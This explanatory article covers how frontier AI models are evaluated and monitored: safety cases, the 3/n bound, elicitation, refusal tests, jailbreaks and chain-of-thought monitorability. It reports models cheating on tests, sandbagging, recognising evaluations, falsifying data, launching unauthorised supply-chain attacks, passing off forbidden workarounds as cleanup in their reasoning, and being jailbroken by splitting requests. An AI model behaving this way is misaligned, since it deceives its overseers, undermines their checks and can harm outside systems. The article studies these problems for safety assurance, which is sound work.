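# Building safe and transparent AI systems under commercial and national pressure: the practical challenges

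## What safety, transparency and assurance mean for an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Before releasing a model, the developer has to decide whether it is safe enough, and customers, governments and the public then have to decide whether to believe the developer. To settle that, they need what engineers call assurance, which is justified confidence in a safety claim, based on evidence that someone other than the claimant can examine. Developers can supply some of that evidence, but gathering it takes time, and competitors, investors and governments all put pressure on them to release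 the next model soon.

### How developers build and use a model

A model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers don't specify what the network should learn, so no design document lists what the finished model can do, and the developer has to test it to find out.

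Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge. The developer then refines it in post-training, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs the developer wants and penalises others. Sometimes people judge the outputs, and for mathematics and code a program can check the answer. Post-training also teaches many models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Since early 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. A model can therefore gain abilities without a new pretraining run, and tests done before its latest post-training may be out of date.

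The developer also adds safeguards, which are measures that limit harm, such as training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and restricting access. Any safeguard can fail, so companies combine several across training, release and later monitoring. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy as defence-in-depth. A model together with its filters, tools and interface is a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window and web access. Testing a model on its own does not establish whether the system is safe, or vice versa.

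A developer's own staff are often a model's first users, and this internal deployment can begin long before any public release. The public then uses the model as a chatbot or as an agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code shell. Agents work with less supervision, so people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. Some developers also publish the model's weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall them afterwards.

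In practice the stages overlap and developers move back and forth between them. The usual order, with the main check at each stage, looks like this:

| Stage | What the developer does | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers and cleans the training material | Filters for duplicates, private data and dangerous knowledge |
| Pretraining | Trains the base model | Comparison with the trend of earlier models, to catch sudden jumps in ability |
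| Post-training | Shapes behaviour by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Tests between training rounds, until the model meets its specification |
| System integration | Adds filters, tools and an interface | Attempts to get harmful outputs past the safeguards |
| Internal deployment | Puts the model to work inside the company | Monitoring by the company itself, mostly out of outsiders' sight |
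| Release decision | Chooses who gets access, and on what terms | Evaluations of dangerous abilities and behaviour, some of them by outsiders |
| After release | Updates the system and responds to problems | Usage monitoring and incident reports |

### What "safe" could mean

For most products, an industry standard defines how safe is safe enough for a particular use. People rightly hold a diagnostic device to a higher standard than a spelling checker. In *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues point out that this approach fails for a general-purpose model, which can help design an aircraft or test a drug depending on its instructions. They would base the standard on capability instead. They argue that a drone built for family photographs but able to carry heavy payloads should receive the same scrutiny as one built to carry them.

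Safety engineers traditionally define safety by the setting in which a system is used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes from the field a definition in which a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", and outside that setting the word has no fixed meaning. This partly holds even for frontier models, since the same weights pose less risk behind filters with vetted customers than as a free download. But a developer that offers a chatbot to everyone is, in effect, offering it for every application. The workable approach seems to be for capability to determine how thoroughly to look for risks, and for the setting to determine what counts as safe enough. Developers' safety frameworks, written rules that link levels of capability to required safeguards, roughly follow this approach.

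Janků and colleagues also say a model would be safer if it were interpretable (people could examine how it reaches decisions), corrigible (they could correct it or shut it down) and boundable (they could confine it to set limits). They consider a model less safe if it is complex or able to work in new domains, although the ability to work in new domains is a large part of what customers pay for.

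A safety claim also has to specify which harm it covers. Someone may misuse a model that works as intended, or a model may malfunction by inventing a fact or, if it is an agent, taking an action nobody asked for. Evidence about one of these risks is little help in assessing the other.

### Three kinds of transparency

People use the word "transparent" of a model, of a company and of a product, and each time they mean something different.

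A model is transparent to its developers when they can tell how it arrives at its outputs. No frontier model is fully transparent in this sense, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the poor understanding of models' inner workings among the main technical obstacles to managing risk. Developers have access to all of a model's weights, but reading them does not show why the model refused one request and granted another. The model's chain of thought is easier to read, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

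Transparency about the developer's conduct means that outsiders can see how a company trains, tests and safeguards its models, and how it decides to release them. Developers usually report a new model's tests, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that details of how the company arrived at the results can be scant. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now". Outsiders know least about models that companies use only internally. Companies have a fair reason for some of this secrecy, since full disclosure would give their trade secrets to rivals, but the secrecy also keeps independent researchers from checking what developers report.

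Users need to know what the product does badly. Current systems sometimes fabricate information, perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data, and can go wrong after a simple error in the middle of a long project. These failures may not be obvious from the output, since an invented reference can read as smoothly as a real one. Early evidence also points to automation bias, a tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny.

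Progress in one of these areas does not bring progress in the others. A company could publish every test result it has and still not know why its model misbehaved. Even a long, candid system card does little to help someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Aviation, railways and offshore engineering also use them, and regulators in some industries require them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a possible safety case covering a model's ability to assist cyberattacks.

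In their notation, a claim is a statement about the world, such as "the model cannot help attackers". Evidence is whatever supports a claim directly, such as a test result, an expert's judgement or an independent review. An argument connects the two, usually by decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones, and works only if they together cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be tested with a testable one, and works only if the two are similar. Anyone using the notation must state these conditions as separate claims. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

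Nobody can test the claim "this model cannot give a novice serious help with a cyberattack" without defining "novice" and "serious". Goemans and colleagues define them using a scale of attacker skill. Their novice is a "technical non-expert", and the model gives serious help if it raises that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher at finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They start near the bottom of the scale because they reason that a model too weak for the simplest attacks is unlikely to matter for harder ones. This overlooks the possibility that a model might save an expert weeks of work without making a novice competent, and Goemans and colleagues themselves list the scale and frequency of attacks as matters for further research.

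Evaluators cannot let volunteers attack a power grid, so they substitute capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set of exercises tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To interpret the scores, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do using only internet search. They can then measure the model in two ways, by having non-experts attempt the exercises with its help and by having it attempt them as an agent. They test it as an agent because an attacker with some skill could build one and get further than by chatting with the model.

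Suppose, hypothetically, that unaided non-experts solve 10 exercises in 100 and apprentices solve 40. If non-experts with the model solve 14 and the agent solves 12, the results support the claim. If the agent solves 45, the results cast serious doubt on the claim, however the non-experts score. A low score is weaker evidence than a high score, which shows an ability, because the attempt may have failed to bring out an ability that exists.

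Most of the defeaters arise from that difference. The evaluators may have put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools and further training. Attackers, especially states, may have better training data than the evaluators. Volunteers in a study may try less hard than criminals. Scores on separate exercises may miss what happens when someone combines the skills. Goemans and colleagues add that a company in a hurry to release has a commercial incentive to choose tasks its model does badly. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered frontier models very unlikely to be capable of this. But in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which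 makes that assumption harder to rely on.

Such exercises cover only familiar types of attack. For new types, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. But harm might spread faster than anyone can respond, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

The example rests entirely on inability, meaning that the model is safe because it is too weak to do the harm. That was the simplest argument available in 2024, but it is becoming harder to make. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In cybersecurity, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Once a model passes the threshold, its developer needs another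 argument. The developer can argue from control (the safeguards prevent the harm) or trustworthiness (the model could do the harm but reliably will not). Janků and colleagues add deference to credible AI advisers, for systems much more powerful than today's. Safety based on control is more conditional because it lasts only while the safeguards work, and users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

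Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in testing. In their view, AI developers mostly use safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. This criticism is partly unfair to Goemans and colleagues, whose template includes monitoring and revision after release, and who said that a full case across a model's life did not seem feasible. But it is fair about the earlier stages, because their cyber template has almost nothing on choices about data or training methods that might have kept the dangerous ability out of the model.

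### Who makes the claims and who checks them

Developers make the safety claims about their models and hold most of the evidence for them. A few dozen independent organisations worldwide test models or review companies' safety practices. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. It also plays a role in the government's framework for testing them before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

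The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and has helped develop safety cases for them. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. US states have begun to act on their own. California is among the governments that want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

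### The scale of the pressure

Anthropic's IPO filing shows how much money depends on the next model. The company's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. By 30 September it had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, more than fifty times the quarter's revenue. Nearly all of the spending is for computing power and infrastructure. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models. It also warns them that AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" through misuse or a high degree of autonomy, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports.

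Models change faster than most safety procedures assume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, estimated that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months, or grows a little over threefold in a year. Exercises that were too hard for one model may be too easy to tell its successors apart a year later. Evaluators then have to write new exercises and find new volunteers before they can test the claim again.

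## What tests before release can and cannot show

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators also test safeguards by trying to get past them. Companies do much of this work themselves, and outside organisations repeat or extend some of it before a release.

### The steps of an evaluation

Evaluators first choose a risk, then write tasks that stand in for it. For Zero Energy, a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026, the risk was that a model could break into a well-defended company network without human help. AISI spent five months building a simulated network for a fictional research company and, unlike in its earlier tests, did not plant a route for the attacker to find, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

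The next step is elicitation. AISI gave the models a machine loaded with hacking tools and switched off the safeguards that would have interfered. It ran the task repeatedly because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Scoring was easy because success meant recovering a scrambled form of the password that controls the research part of the network.

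Most risks are hard to test directly. Evaluators cannot rehearse building a biological weapon, so they test a model's knowledge and planning instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that these tests arguably leave out the physical obstacles to making a weapon. Those obstacles are the main reason some experts doubt that a chatbot could help an amateur much. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its protections as a precaution.

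In the last step, the developer compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its safety framework calls for stricter safeguards. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Teams of specialists worked through biological scenarios with the model's help, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that it was unclear what higher number would have reversed it. Without such a number, outsiders cannot check whether the decision follows from the scores, even though they can see both.

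### How much a clean record proves

If an evaluator runs *n* independent trials of a system whose true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When no failures are seen, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make that result even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*.

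A system that completes 3,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.1%. For a product with a million uses a day, that is up to 1,000 failures a day. Lowering that upper bound to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure. This is feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but hardly for long agent tasks. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and duration, even 3,000 runs of Zero Energy would cost about half a million dollars and take more than five years of running time in total.

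The formula also assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the situations in which the model will be used, and evaluators can rarely arrange that. They tend to write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times. If 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios repeated 30 times, and the model does much the same thing on every repeat, the evidence is closer to what 100 independent trials would provide, and the bound rises to about 3%.

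Matching the mix of test situations to real use is harder still. In one experiment, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside software projects unrelated to its task. The model worked on simulated hacking exercises that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to be available by accident. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited its use. A test suite split evenly between the two sets of instructions would give a failure rate of about 6%, while one with the prohibition in nine of every ten runs would give about 1.6%. To know which is closer to the rate in real use, AISI would have to know how future users will word their instructions.

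Even a very long clean record may apply only to the setting that produced it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave the same model a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Gooding reports that it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data could cause, and the model never falsified any. The 3/*n* bound for those 20,000 runs is 0.015%, less than a tenth of the 0.17% rate that Apollo observed without the explanation. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded it to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

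### Drawing out what a model can do

When evaluators test an agent, they are also testing its harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on the company's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, when the harness used compaction to preserve relevant information during long runs, so an evaluator testing without compaction would have judged the model less dangerous.

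Test scores also depend on how many tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) a model is allowed to use. When AISI raised the limit on one of its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report such a score as a lower bound for the harness and token limit used, along with the expected cost of a success. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of twenty and each attempt costs $50, an attacker can expect to pay about $1,000 per success. A criminal group may consider that cheap, even though a 5% success rate sounds low.

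How hard evaluators should push a model depends on the claim they are testing. To find out whether a dangerous ability exists, they should use the best setup that a capable user could reasonably assemble. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and choose the harness or set of harnesses in advance. OpenAI asks people who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. That makes sense for finding abilities, since many users will work through Codex. But OpenAI also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing systems, and a tool built around its own models could give them an advantage over a rival's.

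### When the model cheats

Better elicitation guards against scores that are too low, but scores can also be too high if the model finds a way to pass without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

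METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs like these:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
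|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures assumes that it could not have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Discarding them removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR considered none of the three resulting figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, citing other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it.

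Other models have cheated in tests too. METR's first estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours when human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. The Decoder reports that AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises in July 2026 and caught all of them cheating. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated less often than GPT-5.4 in AISI's tests, in 12.6% of runs, but METR found a higher rate for Sol than for any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR suspects that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats, which would explain the difference.

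Cheating also makes it harder to decide what the score should measure. Someone who wants an honest programming assistant should count runs in which the model cheated as failures. But finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is a hacking skill, so an evaluator worried about cyberattacks has reason to count it toward the score.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods rely on the assumption that a model acts in a test as it would elsewhere. A model may act differently if it can recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

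Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to protect an ability or its own release. It gave the model tasks in a context where the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block the release. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on both versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on another task. But when Apollo reviewed the model's written reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its behaviour in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples. The scores therefore can't show whether the model answered correctly because it has no inclination to sandbag or because it suspected a test.

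Apollo had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. Gooding reports that the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo also had only three days to test the model. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's good conduct.

These percentages count only the suspicions that a model puts into words, so the true rates could be higher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also concedes that its measures of awareness are imperfect and worries about models that are both aware of being evaluated and able to deceive.

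Developers have responded by making tests more realistic. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* added such measures to a tool that generates test conversations automatically. But removing every clue is hard. AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and took some precautions to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

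A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. GPT-6 Astra often suspected that AISI's simulated internet was fake, and it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. If so, the attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. But AISI also warned, as Gooding notes, that other models had wrongly declared a real environment simulated before taking unauthorised actions there. A model that attacks because it thinks it is in a test could therefore still harm real systems.

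### Single prompts and refusal rates

Many safety tests of ordinary chatbots send the model one harmful request and check whether it refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, criticizes this approach. The paper admits that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, Anthropic means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". A refusal rate is narrower than the paper's definition of a safety evaluation, which is a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be.

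A model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm would get a perfect refusal score, yet someone in crisis needs a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants a model to help with legitimate requests while withholding the operational details that would enable harm, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company therefore recommends measuring needless refusals of harmless requests alongside compliance with harmful ones. Otherwise, a developer could improve its safety score by making the model less useful.

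Anthropic objects to testing with single prompts because people usually extract harmful material by escalating gradually. In its example, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent, but the whole conversation can reveal an intention to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, so the conversation develops differently every time. According to Business Standard, the model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

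Counting a conversation as a failure if any reply in it fails is a stricter test, but the score then depends on the length of the conversation. If a model had a 1% chance of failing on each reply, independently of the others, it would fail about 18% of 20-reply conversations. Two developers' failure rates are therefore not directly comparable if their test conversations differ in length.

Anthropic bases its advice on its own experience, and its earlier results show why the choice of test matters. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests involving clear risk, and its predecessor, Opus 4.1, to 97.2%. Scores this close to 100% leave little room to tell a good model from a better one. Cisco, which has a commercial interest in AI security, attacked 15 leading models. Depending on the model, 2.19% to 64.91% of single-prompt attempts succeeded, and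 7.89% to 88.30% succeeded when the attacker could adapt over several turns.

Long conversations also take longer to grade, so developers increasingly use another AI model to grade them. Anthropic warns that these graders can miss harmful information and give higher scores to long answers and to models from their own developer. A grader may pass a harmful answer because it comes with a warning. The company advises checking automated grades against those of human experts.

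### Why persistent users get past safeguards

A tester makes a limited number of attempts and reports how many succeeded, while an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers should do better, because they learn from each refusal.

Attackers also share what they learn. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests, so many unskilled people can use what one skilled person finds. AISI's experts found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and they then built a harness to apply it automatically throughout a long task. OpenAI concludes that a test meant to show resistance to expert misuse has to include attacks of this strength. A test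 that only rewords requests in simple ways can show only that the safeguard resists simple rewording.

A person can divide a harmful project into parts that each have an innocent use, and a safeguard that blocked every such part would also block many honest users. In tests on fraud and cybercrime, AISI got more assistance from models when it split requests into harmless-looking pieces, although the models gave little practical help with complex crimes overall.

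Safeguards are nevertheless improving. By December 2025 AISI had found a way around the protections of every system it had tested, but the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Several hours of expert work will deter many casual users but is a small obstacle for a determined group, so developers also monitor use after release.

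### What tests establish well

Tests are much better at showing that an ability exists than that it is absent, because successes can prove the ability but no number of failures can rule it out. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. With no failures to break in, the calculation behind the 3/*n* bound gives 95% confidence that the model's success rate on that task is at least 78%.

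The test conditions still limit what the result means. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, as Help Net Security reports. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI regards the results as a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

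Comparisons between models are also fairly reliable, because many flaws in a test affect every model that takes it. On 28 September 2026 AISI published a comparison of GPT-6 Astra with two older OpenAI models in simulated hacking exercises, with the cyber safeguards switched off. AISI counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. None of the exercises authorised this. GPT-6 Astra did it in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Only Astra asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval.

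The gap between Astra's 29.2% and Sol's 6.3% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models faced the same simulation. Astra's figure is a poor estimate of how often it would attack outside software in real tasks, since AISI was looking for such attacks and had removed the filters meant to block them. The chief limitation, according to AISI, is that the models may have recognised that they were being tested. If Astra did so more often than Sol, the two results would be affected unequally and the comparison would be less reliable.

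Skill may also explain part of the difference, since AISI can count an attack only if the model is able to complete it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports success rates of 39% for Astra and 17% for Sol on hard hacking challenges against real software and hardware. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult tier.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models' behaviour in the opposite order. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Gooding reports that, in a simulation based on 54,218 of its internal coding tasks, the company recorded 34 higher-severity flags for misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. The two findings can both be true, because OpenAI mostly gave the models ordinary work, while AISI gave them problems on which they were likely to get stuck. Astra may stay within its limits more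 often in routine use but go further beyond them when it cannot find a permitted solution. A customer who wants help with everyday programming could reasonably give more weight to OpenAI's result, while someone planning to leave an agent alone with a hard problem should pay more attention to AISI's.

AISI drew on earlier incidents when it assessed Astra, and it thinks evaluators could use this approach on a much larger scale. The approach works for failures that someone has already seen. How to find failures that no previous model has shown is, in AISI's words, "an urgent and open technical question".

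## Seeing how a model reaches its answers

A low test score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it is hiding one. To investigate, evaluators can either read the model's chain of thought or use interpretability, which means analysing the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another during computation. Developers rely more on reading the chain of thought. A model's monitorability is the extent to which an observer can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

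### Why models write readable reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time, passing the text so far through its layers for each token. A standard model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do before the token appears. If a problem needs more steps, the text becomes part of the calculation, because the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back on the next pass, much as a person uses paper to multiply two long numbers.

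Developers strengthen this habit with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the common recipe: the developer fine-tunes a base model on long worked solutions, then rewards it for correct results. If the reward depends only on the result, the reasoning can take whatever form helps. It mostly comes out as ordinary language because the model learned from human writing, not because anyone designed it for oversight. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, calls this a "happy coincidence that we want to hang onto" in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

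In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organisations recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that developers invest in monitoring models' written reasoning. They warned that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor this reasoning might be fragile. A year later, investigators relied on such reasoning to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face.

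### How developers can lose it

Developers can lose readable reasoning by rewarding or punishing the reasoning text itself. If a model writes that it is going to cheat and is penalised for writing so, it can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it, and the penalty doesn't favour either. The model may still cheat, but without writing anything that would let a monitor detect it.

Models may also write down less of their reasoning without anyone intending it. A stronger base model can do in a single pass what its predecessor had to work out in writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps as their perplexity falls, that is, as they get better at predicting the next token. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability,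 a model's ability to shape its reasoning text on demand. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Some designs save money by having the model do part of its reasoning without writing it out. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before producing any text. Each pass can advance the reasoning, but none of the intermediate results appear in words. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies finding that such models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hiding part of the reasoning also makes it harder for a rival to train a cheaper model on it.

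Developers could keep more of a model's reasoning visible by using a smaller model with a longer chain of thought. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's earlier research found that such a model can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power to reach the same result, and the extra computing adds up over millions of requests.

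### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by OpenAI researchers, tests a model by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first one did. Some tests change one thing in the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Others use problems with few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In a third group, the monitor has to identify a property of the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated to pass its tests.

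The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

A monitor with a respectable score can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra. If those were the only real cases, the monitor with a score of 0.72 would catch about 27 of them and raise some 5,400 false alarms. A company that wants to alert its security staff only to real emergencies needs a far lower rate of false alarms, and usually has to accept missing more cases as a result.

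The researchers found that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and monitors that could read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the code for computing the score (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so other developers can run much of the same suite.

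Tests that add a hint or other influence come closest to measuring faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects the real cause of an answer. The evaluator knows what changed and can compare answers with and without it. If the answers shift but the reasoning doesn't mention the change, the reasoning has left out part of the cause. OpenAI found this in GPT-6 Astra on a set of health questions built around a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted the model's answers, but its reasoning, even when long, gave what looked like an independent justification. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

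This method works on influences that an evaluator can add and remove. It can't check the reasoning behind a single answer in real use, where nobody has a second version to compare. It also measures averages, so a model that passes may still leave out the real cause in some cases.

### What OpenAI and AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in the model's chain-of-thought monitorability. Much of the decrease came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, and more were empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap in monitorability largely closed when the two models' reasoning was equally long. In a coding test, the gap persisted among short samples, partly because Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as routine code cleanup, while Sol was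 more likely to describe it as bypassing a rule.

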